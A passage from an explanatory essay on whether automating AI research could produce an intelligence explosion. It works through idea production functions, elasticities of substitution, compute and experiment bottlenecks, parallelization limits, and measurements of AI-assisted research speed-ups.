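| Lines of code added per engineer per day | 8 times the 2024 level by the second quarter of 2026 | Counts quantity, not quality |
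| Staff's estimates of their own output with AI | 4 times, the median of 130 people in March 2026 | Self-reported |
| Speed-up of code that trains a small model | 3 times in May 2025, 52 times in April 2026 | Someone else set the goal and the test |
| Success on the most open-ended coding tasks | 76% in May 2026, up 50 points in six months | Claude judged what counted as success |
| Choosing a better next step than the researcher did | 51% in November 2025, 64% in April 2026 | Only covers moments when the researcher had gone off course, and Claude was the judge |

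Anthropic states most of these cautions itself. It says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, and it expects the true uplift in March to have been somewhat below fourfold. Surveys elsewhere found smaller gains. Technical workers surveyed by METR in early 2026 reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. METR is a more independent source, but its survey still relies on people judging their own productivity.

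The 52-fold speed-up is the most impressive of these results, since a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold one. But a large gain on one part of the work may do little for the whole. If training a model consists of two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI makes one of them 52 times as efficient, the total computing power needed falls by just under half. No further improvement to that process can bring the total below half. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates while AI improves the parts it is good at and stalls when the other parts use most of the computing power.

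Anthropic has also let Claude run a research project on how well a weak AI model can supervise a stronger one. Two people working for about a week closed 23 per cent of the gap between the worst and best possible results. A group of AI agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-size models. But the agents designed every experiment themselves, so the project is better evidence of automated research than counts of code.

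None of these measurements gives the elasticity in the condition, because none compares the speed of research using one model with its speed using a slightly better one. One outside sign of the overall pace is the length of task that AI can complete. According to Anthropic, that length used to double every seven months and more recently doubled every four, which is 1.75 times as fast. This speedup is an imperfect check on the claimed uplift, because larger training runs also lengthen the tasks models can complete.

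Forecasts differ partly because they concern different events. In a METR pilot study from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance that effective computing power, which combines chips and algorithms, would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median superforecaster, a person with an unusually good forecasting record, gave 8 per cent. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 per cent chance that an AI system could build its own successor without help by the end of 2028. This could happen without effective computing power growing three times as fast. A system that builds its successor unaided satisfies Good's third step, but the fourth still depends on r.

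Anthropic argues that its evidence implies "compounding acceleration" even if Claude never learns to choose good research questions, because people could spend all their time choosing them while Claude did the rest. But if choosing questions takes 5 per cent of the work and everything else becomes instant, research goes at most twenty times as fast. The effect of a fixed speedup, even an enormous one, fades as ideas get harder to find. The acceleration would compound only if each new model also made the choosing faster or better.

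## What superintelligence adds to a larger number of researchers

When the software in a fully automated laboratory becomes twice as efficient, the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, but the researchers are no cleverer. Ord therefore calls this an efficiency explosion, or a labour explosion, and thinks that a model of an actual *intelligence* explosion is still missing. Good imagined a machine that thinks better than any person, which is different from having ten million machines that each think as well as a person.

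Ord considers the labour models something of a lower bound on the speed of progress. A laboratory can use its AI researchers to make AI either more efficient or more intelligent. If it chooses well, it will work on intelligence only when that helps more, so having the choice cannot slow it down. But the bound holds only if the rest of the model is right. If research runs short of something that neither more researchers nor more intelligent ones can supply, progress will be slower than the labour models predict.

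### Where better thinking enters the equation

The idea production function, δ R^λ A^(1−β), has no term for intelligence, so a modeller has to include it in one of the existing terms. The simplest choice is δ. If each AI researcher has twice as many useful ideas as a human expert, δ doubles. In the earlier example with an r of 1.2, this cuts the time to infinity from eleven months to five and a half. With an r of 0.8, progress starts twice as fast but still slows down, because δ doesn't affect whether growth accelerates.

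Better coordination would raise λ, since AI researchers who shared all their notes would duplicate less work. If β is 0.5, raising λ from 0.4 to 0.6 moves r from 0.8 to 1.2, so progress speeds up instead of slowing down. However, a million copies of one model may all have the same idea at once, which would make λ lower for AI than for people.

Superintelligence's effect on β depends on why ideas get harder to find. One reason is that researchers have more to learn before they reach the frontier, which the economist Benjamin Jones called the burden of knowledge in 2009. People now finish their doctorates later and work in larger teams. Aghion and colleagues suggest that this burden might not hold back an AI that can absorb far more of what is known. But if the easy ideas are running out, even a more capable researcher would face the same shortage.

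The estimates of β do not separate these two causes. For the whole economy, with β at 3.1 and λ at 1, r exceeds 1 only if β falls below 1. So the burden of knowledge would have to account for more than two thirds of the rising difficulty, and AI would have to remove that part entirely.

All of these are one-time changes. But if each generation of AI is more intelligent than the last, δ keeps rising along with A. If δ rises in proportion to A^η, the growth rate of A increases whenever λ + η is greater than β, so progress can accelerate even if r is below 1.

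### How many copies a better model is worth

Cunningham and colleagues build intelligence into the count of researchers. They write effective AI labour as

K C^γ,

where K is the computing power that runs AI researchers and C is the capability of each one. A 1 per cent rise in C is worth as much as γ per cent more computing power. They set C equal to e raised to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so the older estimates of 15 to 30 per cent more copies per point correspond to a γ of 0.15 to 0.3.

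Suppose a laboratory makes training three times as efficient. It could train an equally good model with a third of the computation and, as the labour models assume, run three times as many copies. Or it could use as much computation as before and get a model that scores about 7.1 points higher. The table compares how the two choices affect the feedback loop in a laboratory where AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips.

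| | More copies | Better model, γ = 0.15 | Better model, γ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research effort after training efficiency triples | 3 times | 2.9 times | 8.5 times |
| r needed for progress to accelerate | 1 | 1.03 | 0.51 |

At the lower value of γ, a better AI model is about as useful as more copies, so intelligence adds almost nothing to the labour model. Progress accelerates at the higher value, even if r is barely above one half.

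Over the longer period from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.8, a gain of 16 points, one copy of the newer model would be worth 11 copies of the older one if γ is 0.15, and 122 if γ is 0.3. Cunningham and colleagues warn that the estimates are out of date and combine two studies that used different tasks and generations of models.

The formula also assumes that enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. That is reasonable if a weak model solves a problem once in a hundred attempts and somebody can check the answers easily, because a hundred copies will usually find a solution. It fails if the weak model never solves the problem or nobody can tell which answer is right. A single exponent also doesn't capture how uneven AI's abilities are. Recent models beat people given 8 to 40 hours on an optimisation problem, but they solve few complex debugging problems.

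### Choosing among combinations

Greater intelligence might help most in deciding which ideas to try. In *Recombinant Growth*, Weitzman (1998) modelled new ideas as combinations of old ones, much as an agricultural research station crosses existing plants to get better varieties. He concluded that growth is limited less by the supply of possible ideas than by people's ability to turn them into something usable.

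The essay *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* illustrates his model with an economy that starts with 100 ideas and tests every pair. One pair in a hundred produces a new idea that people can combine with others. The table continues the example, rounding down.

| Round | Ideas at the start | Untested pairs | Pairs that work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 4,950 | 49 |
| 1 | 149 | 6,076 | 60 |
| 2 | 209 | 10,710 | 107 |
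| 3 | 316 | 28,034 | 280 |
| 4 | 596 | 127,540 | 1,275 |
| 5 | 1,871 | 1.6 million | 15,720 |
| 6 | 17,591 | 153 million | 1.5 million |

If each test costs $1 million, all of US output in 2020 would pay for 21 million tests. That is enough until round 6, when testing every pair would cost more than seven times that output. From then on, the number of ideas depends on the research budget, and 21 million tests yield 210,000 ideas. The economy can still grow exponentially, because each new idea brings in income that pays for more tests.

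An AI that could tell in advance which pairs will work would need only 1.5 million tests in round 6, which the country can afford. The next round would start with about 1.5 million ideas, which form over a trillion pairs. About 12 billion of those would work, but the budget would still cover only 21 million tests. Perfect selection therefore postpones the limit by one round and afterwards yields a hundred times as many ideas for the same money. That could raise the growth rate permanently, but only once, because perfect selection cannot improve further. A singularity in Weitzman's model requires that combining ideas keep getting easier.

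This example treats all working ideas as equally good, but the light bulb was valuable mainly because it was better than a candle. *Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones 2021) instead assigns each combination a random productivity from a distribution in which very high values are extremely rare. If that distribution is the standard normal curve, researchers must try about six combinations on average to beat a productivity of 1 and more than three million to beat 5. Jones shows that the number of possible combinations can grow just fast enough to offset this increasing difficulty, so the best one improves at a steady exponential rate.

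But his result holds only if sorting through all the combinations takes no effort. If examining each one takes effort, progress slows down. If productivity follows the normal curve, for example, an AI that examined a million times as many combinations would raise the best productivity from 5 to only about 7.2. To do much better, it would have to predict which combinations are worth examining.

Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2019), in *Finding Needles in Haystacks*, separate knowing more ideas from sorting combinations better. In their model, one researcher can draw on A^κ of the world's A ideas, with κ between 0 and 1 (they write φ for κ). These ideas form Z = 2^(A^κ) combinations, and the number of discoveries is proportional to

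(Z^θ − 1)/θ,

where a higher θ means that the researcher gets more out of a larger set of combinations. As θ approaches zero, the expression becomes the natural logarithm of Z, which is proportional to A^κ. That is the standard idea production function with 1−β equal to κ.

If an AI search tool lets a researcher draw on 30 ideas instead of 20, the number of combinations rises from about a million to about a billion, as the table shows.

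| θ | Discoveries with 20 ideas | Discoveries with 30 ideas | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 21 | 1.5 times |
| 0.1 | 30 | 70 | 2.3 times |
| 0.5 | 2,046 | 65,534 | 32 times |

AI can help with both parts. BenchSci, a product that Agrawal and colleagues describe, raises κ by searching millions of papers to tell biologists which compounds work in their experiments. Atomwise raises θ by predicting which molecules might make good drugs.

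A higher κ can change the growth path even if θ is zero. With λ at 0.4, raising κ from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers β from 0.5 to 0.2 and raises r from 0.8 to 2. If θ stayed above zero forever, discoveries would eventually grow faster than any power of A, and in the smooth equation A would reach infinity in finite time. Agrawal and colleagues do not expect this, because they think that even a superintelligent AI would eventually face too many combinations to search. A set of 266 ideas has about as many combinations as there are atoms in the observable universe. Each extra idea doubles the number of combinations, so 40 more ideas cancel out a trillionfold increase in search speed.

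But people have never searched by trying every combination either, so this argument is weaker than the large numbers make it seem. The mathematician Henri Poincaré wrote that useless combinations never entered an inventor's mind. The US patent office sorts inventions into more than 150,000 detailed categories, far too many for anyone to try every combination, but people still invent things. An AI that judged combinations better than people do could speed up research for a long time while trying only a tiny fraction of them.

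It is unclear how good AI's judgement is. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which reviewers rated AI's research ideas highly compared with people's, and a 2026 study that found weaknesses in how AI chose research and carried it out. A high rating is also only a prediction. Thomas Edison tested thousands of filaments for his light bulb, and even if an AI had predicted the best ten, someone would still have had to make and test them.

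### Intelligence has no natural unit

We can measure efficiency as a number of researchers, but we have no comparable unit for intelligence. The estimate of 0.15 to 0.3 for γ depends on the scale used for capability, C. If C were e raised to a tenth of the score instead of the full score, γ would be 1.5 to 3, even though the models were the same. Capability would appear to affect research ten times as strongly, and efficiency would appear to affect capability a tenth as strongly, but the product of the two effects would not change.

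Whether chess programs improve linearly or exponentially also depends on the scale used. In chess ratings, a gain of 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds of beating a given opponent by ten. A program that gains 400 points per decade therefore improves linearly in rating but exponentially in odds. Ord notes that papers often call progress in chess linear without considering the odds.

Whether growth accelerates can also depend on the scale used to measure capability. If capability on one scale is e^(t²), its growth rate keeps rising, but the growth rate of its logarithm, t², keeps falling. A singularity is harder to remove by changing the scale, because when a quantity becomes infinite, so does its logarithm. Ord shows that a singularity on one scale is always a singularity on another if each scale rises without limit whenever the other does.

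Some pairs of scales fail that test. Suppose an AI system gets 10 per cent of its tasks wrong, and its error rate falls by one percentage point a month.

| Month | Error rate | Average number of tasks per error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10 |
| 5 | 5% | 20 |
| 8 | 2% | 50 |
| 9 | 1% | 100 |
| 10 | 0% | infinite |

The last column exactly follows the hyperbola with ε = 1, but its infinity in month 10 means only that accuracy reaches 100 per cent. Ord compares this to the edge of a black hole, where the original equations also contained an infinity. Physicists took decades to establish that this infinity came only from their choice of coordinates.

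He thinks that METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete, is somewhat like the time between errors. An infinite horizon would mean perfect reliability on one kind of computer work, but the system might still be less creative than a person or need far more examples to learn something new. It also would not necessarily shorten the time each round of self-improvement takes, which a singularity requires.

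Researchers don't even agree on what a scale of intelligence should measure. The AI researcher François Chollet argued in 2019 that intelligence is the ability to learn new skills efficiently, rather than the number of skills a system already has. By that definition, an efficiency explosion could itself be an intelligence explosion, provided the systems came to need less data and experience as well as less computation.

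### Where intelligence might level off

Ord lists several ceilings that could stop an intelligence explosion, although people often assume that it would end only at perfect rationality. These ceilings have very different consequences.

| Ceiling | Why progress stops | What would follow |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence itself | Even a perfect reasoner needs experiments and cannot predict chaotic systems | Every explosion that got this far would end at the same level, still short of knowing everything |
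| Intelligence per unit of resources | The best possible hardware and software are already running on everything within reach | Further gains require more matter and energy, and the solar system has only one star |
| The type of hardware | Silicon chips are as good as they can be | Growth pauses until someone develops another kind of computer |
| The type of algorithm | Neural networks are as good as they can be | A different approach could start another explosion on the same chips |
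| Training data | Nobody has recorded some of the necessary information | AI is brilliant at some things and poor at others |
| The starting AI | The first system is unable to make the improvements that would take it further | Explosions that begin with different systems may end at different levels |

Simulations of an explosion combine several of these ceilings in one number, the assumed limit on software gains. Some growth could continue after the second ceiling was reached, but expansion beyond the solar system would be slow. At a constant speed, the volume of space within reach grows with the cube of time, so a thousand years after setting out it would be growing by only 0.3 per cent a year.

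AI capability may grow with little warning that it is approaching a ceiling. In the simplest model of levelling off, an AI at 1 per cent of its maximum capability still has 99 per cent of its original percentage growth rate. If that original rate doubles capability every month, the AI reaches half its maximum less than seven months later, and only then has its percentage growth rate fallen by half.

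Other technologies can also have limits. Aghion and colleagues consider an AI whose ability at cognitive tasks becomes infinite in finite time. In one version of their model, progress at physical tasks is proportional to a positive power of that ability, so this progress becomes infinite too. They also suggest an alternative in which the productivity of physical tasks cannot exceed a fixed maximum, however intelligent the AI becomes.

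## Inputs that AI cannot replace

A laboratory with a million brilliant AI researchers would still have to test their ideas, which takes computers and time. A shortage of tests would do little harm if more thinking could make up for it, but otherwise most of the researchers would spend their time waiting. The elasticity of substitution measures how well one input can make up for another. The result that growth explodes once AI does 13 per cent of all tasks is based on an assumed elasticity of exactly 1.

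Let X be the work that AI can do and Z all the other work. The usual formula for combining them into research effort is

R = (a X^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−a) Z^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)).

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution (in earlier formulas it measured how strongly ideas raise output), and a is the weight of X, between 0 and 1. If X becomes 1 per cent cheaper relative to Z, a laboratory minimising its costs will use σ per cent more X for each unit of Z.

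With σ at one half, the formula simplifies to

1/R = a/X + (1−a)/Z,

which is the arithmetic of a job done in stages, where the times add up. Suppose half the time goes on writing code and half on testing it. If AI makes the coding instant, the testing still takes as long as before, so the job takes half the time and output only doubles. If AI makes 90 per cent of the tasks instant, output rises tenfold, and if it makes 99 per cent instant, output rises a hundredfold. So the step from 90 to 99 per cent multiplies output as much as the first 90 per cent did.

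These limits apply if people stay in their old jobs. If everyone whose task disappears moves to the remaining tasks and is equally good at them, the limits rise to 4, 100 and 10,000.

When σ = 1, the formula becomes R = X^a Z^(1−a), and R has no upper limit. The table shows what happens when AI speeds up half the tasks and nobody changes jobs.

| Speed-up of half the tasks | Output, σ = 1/2 | Output, σ = 1 | Output, σ = 2 |
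|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times | 4.3 times |
| 100 times | 1.98 times | 10 times | 30 times |
| 1 million times | just under 2 times | 1,000 times | 250,000 times |
| infinite | 2 times | infinite | infinite |

The three columns are fairly close in the first row but very different in the third, so experience with modest speed-ups is poor evidence about the effects of an enormous one.

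### Weak links in the economy

Aghion and colleagues consider an elasticity σ below 1 the natural case. If σ were above 1 in research, accumulating machines would be enough to make growth explode, even if no more tasks were automated. With σ below 1, growth depends on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". They note that the fastest computer of 2016 did about 10^11 times as many operations per second as Colossus, the British codebreaking computer of 1943, yet economic growth did not speed up. Power stations, which are just as essential, became only modestly more efficient over the same period, and thermodynamics limits further gains.

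The same reasoning explains why a fast-improving industry tends to shrink as a share of the economy, which economists call Baumol's cost disease. Farming became so productive that food got cheap, but people didn't want to eat much more, so they now spend most of their money on other things. In one simulation by Aghion and colleagues, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year. Automation approaches 100 per cent, but the goods that machines make never account for much more than a third of GDP. Workers earn the other two thirds by doing the few remaining tasks.

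Charles Jones calls such tasks weak links, because a chain is only as strong as its weakest link. In *AI and Our Economic Future* (2026), he points out that a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times as productive, because someone still has to decide what to compute. In the working-paper version, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, he concludes that growth will accelerate only once machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links.

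To put numbers on this, Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, ask what would happen if machines did some group of tasks infinitely well while everything else stayed the same. If the group accounts for a share s of GDP, output rises by a factor of

(1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ)).

They apply this to software, which is about 2 per cent of American GDP, and then to all work that someone could do remotely on a computer, which they assume is a third of GDP.

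| σ | Gain from infinite software | Gain from infinite cognitive work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.7% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |
| 1 | infinite | infinite |

They choose 0.3 for σ, which makes infinite cognitive work worth about 19 per cent of GDP (they report 18). To support a low value, they cite Young (2025), who estimated the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour at 0.4 to 0.5.

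A gain of 19 per cent seems very small for an unlimited supply of thought, partly because the formula leaves the former office workers idle. If they could all do the remaining human jobs as well as the people already in them, and income from machines made up the last third of GDP, the gain at σ = 0.3 would be about 48 per cent. The formula also leaves out research that improves the other tasks, and the gain would be larger still if the cognitive work included it.

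Jones and Tonetti therefore also simulate an economy in which automation speeds up research and research speeds up automation. They base it on American history since 1950, in which machines improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs. Most of the growth came from moving tasks from people to machines. If automation had stopped in 1950 and machines had improved only at the tasks they already did, private business would have lost 87 per cent of its productivity growth up to 2023.

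If AI continues this pattern, growth in the simulation reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. In a second version, the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry did. Income then becomes infinite, but not until around 2060.

The weakest part of the exercise is the measure of past automation. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's research tool how many tasks machines took over in each period, a step they call heroic. If the true pace was half what ChatGPT reported, their minimum estimate of the machines' lead in private business falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. The forecasts have also changed between drafts. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, quotes an earlier draft in which output was 4 per cent higher by 2040 and an explosion might become detectable some time after 2100.

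People who expect faster growth mostly object to the assumed pace of automation. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) puts growth in Jones's fastest scenario at 13 per cent by 2040. The blog's author expects at least 30 per cent, because he thinks automation will come earlier than Jones is willing to consider.

Benjamin Jones (2025) applies similar reasoning to research instead of GDP, using the share of research costs spent on each input. Researchers' salaries are estimated to make up about a third of the cost of training leading AI models. For a laboratory that spends a third of its budget on salaries, the formula above implies that an infinite supply of AI researchers would multiply research effort by 1.2 if σ is 0.3, by 1.5 if σ is 0.5, and infinitely if σ is 1.

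There is also evidence from software development, outside AI research. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 per cent, but releases of finished software by only 30 per cent. These figures are consistent with a σ of one half if coding was 36 per cent of the work of making a release. In that case, infinitely fast coding would raise releases by at most 56 per cent. But the figures are equally consistent with a σ of 1 if coding was 25 per cent of the work, and then faster coding could raise releases without limit. So the study is good evidence that faster coding doesn't carry over fully into finished products, but hardly any evidence about σ.

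### The race between automation and bottlenecks

A weak-link task holds research back only until a machine can do it. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues therefore think growth can still explode if automation spreads fast enough, and the formula for research effort gives the required speed.

Let u be the share of research tasks that people still do, and suppose that machines are so plentiful that only the human tasks hold research up. Research effort is then proportional to u^(−1/(1−σ)), which gives the fourfold rise from halving u in the earlier example with σ at one half. Now suppose that each 1 per cent rise in the technology level lets machines take over v per cent of the remaining tasks. Research effort then rises by v/(1−σ) per cent. This is the quantity called m in the earlier feedback loops, and growth accelerates if m times r is above 1, which means

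v > (1−σ)/r.

The feedback loop needs less new automation when tasks can replace one another more easily and when returns to research are higher. The requirement is for a certain amount of automation per unit of progress, rather than per year, which is why growth stayed steady in the earlier case where machines took over a fixed fraction of the remaining tasks every year.

The table turns the condition into the share of the remaining human tasks that AI has to take over each time algorithmic efficiency doubles.

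| σ | r = 1.2 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 33% | 22% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 16% |
| 0.8 | 11% | 7% |

If the stock of chips is fixed, growth can explode only if r is also above 1, because the number of AI researchers rises only in proportion to efficiency. Otherwise, chips become the scarce input.

Past automation in the wider economy was too slow by this test. In Jones and Tonetti's figures, the share of tasks that people did in American business fell from 67 per cent in 1950 to 19 per cent in 2023, a fall of 1.7 per cent a year, while productivity grew by 1.2 per cent a year. The ratio of these rates gives a v of about 1.4, but with σ and r both at 0.3, v would have needed to be above 2.3. This comparison assumes that machines took over research tasks at the same pace as other tasks. For AI software, with σ at 0.3 and r at 1.2, a v of 0.6 would be enough.

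The condition must still hold as u approaches zero, and the last tasks may be the hardest to automate. Jones and Tonetti give examples of work that people seem likely to do for decades, such as running a kindergarten class or helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. In their simulations, growth explodes if machines eventually do everything. If the human share of tasks keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, growth accelerates slowly. If people keep 3 per cent of the tasks permanently, growth rises at first, then falls back towards the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti put at half a per cent a year.

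An AI laboratory looks easier to automate than the economy as a whole, because nearly all its work happens on computers, unlike jobs such as teaching kindergarten. The inputs most likely to hold it back are therefore things other than human work, which a smarter AI can't simply take over.

### Computing power for experiments

AI researchers test ideas by training models, which takes a lot of computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 10 per cent of its research computing in 2024 for the final training of models it released and the other 90 per cent for experiments. If a laboratory gets a million automated researchers but no new chips, each can run very few experiments.

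There are reasonable arguments on both sides about whether limits on experiments would slow AI research much. Better researchers can choose their experiments more carefully, or learn as much from small ones. But many ideas that work in a small AI model fail in a large one, and researchers can only find out which by testing them in the large one.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to settle the question with 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, covering 2014 to 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that period, and how the laboratories responded should reveal σ. If the relative price of computing halves, a laboratory will use 1.4 times as much computing per researcher if σ is one half, and four times as much if σ is 2.

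The laboratories bought far more computing power. Whitfill and Wu's first estimate of σ is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, or 0.66 after allowing for errors in the data. At that value, AI researchers could easily make up for a shortage of chips.

Whitfill and Wu's second estimate allows for the growth of AI models. An experiment on a model close to the size of the best current one takes far more computing power than it did in 2014, so they replaced computing power with the number of near-frontier experiments it could run. Chips became cheaper, but models grew so fast that the price of each experiment rose faster than wages. Laboratories spent a growing share of their money on computing even as its relative price rose in this sense, so they evidently couldn't do without it. This method puts σ at −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If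 σ is zero, extra researchers are useless unless the number of experiments rises too.

The same purchases of computing power look like a response to low prices if researchers need computing power itself, but like a necessity if they need large experiments. These two interpretations have opposite implications for AI that improves itself on a fixed supply of chips.

| σ | Condition for progress to accelerate on fixed chips |
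|---|---|
| above 1 | r above 1 |
| exactly 1 | r times the weight of researchers above 1 |
| below 1 | β below 0, so that ideas get easier to find |

In the middle row, if researchers have a weight of one third, r has to be above 3. Whitfill and Wu find the condition in the last row fairly implausible, because if it held, a constant number of human researchers could have caused an explosion without any AI.

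Neither estimate deserves much confidence. The laboratories don't publish how much computing they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of what they used for training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. The 90 per cent figure suggests that the true ratio is different, but this wouldn't matter if the ratio never changed. If it did change, both estimates could be wrong. The second could be badly wrong, because a fixed ratio means that the number of near-frontier experiments was the same every year. Many of the wages are also guesses from job advertisements and similar sources, and the staff numbers include people who don't do research.

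On the other hand, the first version also fails a test. If it were correct, adding the size of training runs to the calculation should not have changed the estimate of σ, but the estimate fell from a large positive number to roughly zero. Whitfill and Wu don't choose between the two versions, and Cunningham and colleagues, a group that includes Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

Even a firm finding that σ was below 1 would leave much uncertain. The table shows how far an unlimited number of AI researchers could raise research effort if the number of experiments is fixed and researchers and experiments each have a weight of one half.

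| σ | Largest possible rise in research effort |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.35 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.8 | 16 times |
| 0.9 | 512 times |

With σ at 0.9, the self-improvement would eventually stop, but a laboratory might first make progress that would have taken decades at the old pace. AI could also learn to predict the behaviour of large models from experiments a thousandth of their size, which could let the same chips run a thousand informative experiments instead of one. Whitfill and Wu assume that AI is no better than people at making such predictions.

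### Research that has to happen in sequence

Extra chips let a laboratory run more experiments at once, but they don't make any single experiment finish sooner. If a discovery takes ten experiments, each planned from the results of the last, and each experiment takes three days, the discovery takes a month no matter how many chips and researchers the laboratory has.

The standard models treat λ as a constant, so doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion, whether there are a thousand of them or a trillion. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) argues that λ can't be constant. Because duplicated research adds nothing, more researchers help only if someone can divide the research into different tasks, have people or machines do them at the same time, and combine the results.

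He uses the term "parallelization technology" for the means of dividing up research. Examples would be an accurate factory simulator, in which engineers could test many changes at once instead of one after another, and software that coordinates teams of AI agents. In his model, effective research effort equals either the research inputs or the amount that current parallelization technology can put to use, whichever is smaller. He thinks research inputs were usually the smaller of the two in the past, which would explain why nobody noticed the limit set by parallelization technology. Automated research could increase the number of researchers so fast that they reach that limit.

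What happens then depends on how quickly parallelization technology improves.

| Parallelization technology improves | Result of automating AI research |
|---|---|
| at least as fast as research inputs | the same explosion as in the standard model |
| more slowly than research inputs, but faster than the technological frontier | an explosion, but a slower one |
| only fast enough for ordinary exponential growth | perhaps a higher growth rate, but no lasting acceleration |

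The idea production function can be used to estimate roughly where the line between the last two rows falls. Suppose that the maximum number of researchers a laboratory can use at once rises by p per cent for each 1 per cent rise in efficiency (A). Once this ceiling limits research, p replaces m, so progress accelerates only if p times r is above 1. If r is 1.2, p must be above 0.83, so every doubling of efficiency must raise the ceiling by at least 78 per cent.

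Estimates of r are therefore still useful, because if r is below 1, self-improvement on fixed inputs will not explode in Trammell's model either. But if r is above 1, the outcome also depends on p, which hardly anyone has studied.

New copies of an AI researcher start with everything the others know, and they can share code and experimental records without years of training, so Trammell expects a large one-time jump in how many of them can work together. But copies of one model tend to share blind spots. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. AI researchers are currently much less varied than human ones, though developers could probably make them more varied than humans in time.

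To measure part of this, Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, for the same fixed period. The results would show how large a group can get before extra agents start duplicating each other's work, and repeating the experiment with better coordination software would show how quickly that point moves. Fixing the period would separate the effect of crowding from the rising difficulty of finding ideas. Even with better coordination, calculations inside a training run have to wait for earlier ones, and only faster chips or other technical advances can shorten the wait.

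Trammell still expects automated research to cause a technological explosion, but he argues that the usual evidence for one is incomplete, especially when people use it to predict a date.

### Improvements that need larger models

Some of the measured progress in algorithms may come from old discoveries that save a larger share of computing power in larger models. Suppose one such design cuts the computing power needed for training by a factor of 2 for a small model, 10 for a model 100 times as large, and 50 for one 10,000 times as large. Measured efficiency would then rise as laboratories built bigger models, even without a new discovery. A laboratory that stopped enlarging its models would keep the saving it already had but get no more from that design.

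Gundlach and co-authors (2025) found signs of this in pre-training. According to Cunningham and colleagues, they found that algorithmic efficiency grew by a factor of 1.5 a year for small models and 2.5 a year for frontier models. If research effort tripled every year, r would be 0.37 for small models and 0.83 for frontier models. Both values are below 1, but they leave out the later stages of training, where Ho thinks much of the recent progress happened.

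Even the frontier figure of 2.5 may be too high for AI that improves itself on fixed chips. Models at the frontier were getting larger during the period that Gundlach and co-authors measured, so part of the 2.5 may come from that growth, which a laboratory with fixed chips could not continue. The size of that part depends on how much of the progress came from designs that help larger models more, rather than from changes that help equally at every size.

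Improvements that help large models much more than small ones also make the shortage of experiments worse. An AI that can test its ideas only on small models will find little or no benefit from designs that would be very valuable in large ones, and may discard them. Predicting large-scale results from small-scale tests would help with both problems, but it is hardest for these designs because their benefits change with size.

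### Running out of easy improvements

AI agents already find improvements that people working on the same problem had missed, but most of these are easy ones. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares the agents to short robots in an orchard. The robots quickly and cheaply pick apples that people overlooked, but they can't reach the upper branches, which represent harder improvements.

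In the model, a share h of all possible improvements is within the agents' reach. If people search by an amount H and agents by an amount G, the share still undiscovered is

h e^(−H−G) + (1−h) e^(−H).

More searching by agents shrinks only the first term. The table follows 100 possible improvements, 40 of them within the agents' reach.

| | Within agents' reach | Out of reach | Total left |
|---|---|---|---|
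| Start | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| People find half | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Agents find all they can | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| People find half of the rest | 0 | 15 | 15 |

Without the agents, 25 improvements would be left at the end instead of 15. The agents have moved research forward, but people still find the remaining improvements at the same proportional rate as before. A second group of people would halve the number left again, while a second group of the same agents would find nothing. Cunningham and Shetty estimate very loosely that the agents of March 2026 could improve a well-studied algorithm by as much as a person could in between a week and a month, but running an agent twice does not double the improvement.

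The standard models can't produce this pattern because they represent technology by a single number, A. Of two laboratories with the same A, one may have used up every easy improvement and the other a mixture of easy and hard ones. Agents would help the second laboratory far more.

A public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible shows how human and AI contributions differ in depth. Since May 2024, competitors have set 77 records and cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes. One human contribution, a new method for adjusting the model during training, cut training time by 21 per cent, and developers of much larger models have since adopted it. One contribution made with AI saved about 1.2 per cent by replacing slow loops in the code with faster ready-made functions. Another saved about 0.9 per cent by combining two operations, so that the chip no longer had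 to write intermediate results to memory. Another agent did better in March 2026, when the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let it try about 700 changes to his own training program over two days. It kept around 20 of them and made training about 11 per cent faster. Karpathy called the improvements real, but not yet groundbreaking research.

Agents have improved since then, which the model allows for. Each new generation reaches a higher level than the last, so Cunningham and Shetty expect a burst of progress with each release, followed by diminishing returns until the next. If releases are frequent, the overall trend could look smooth.

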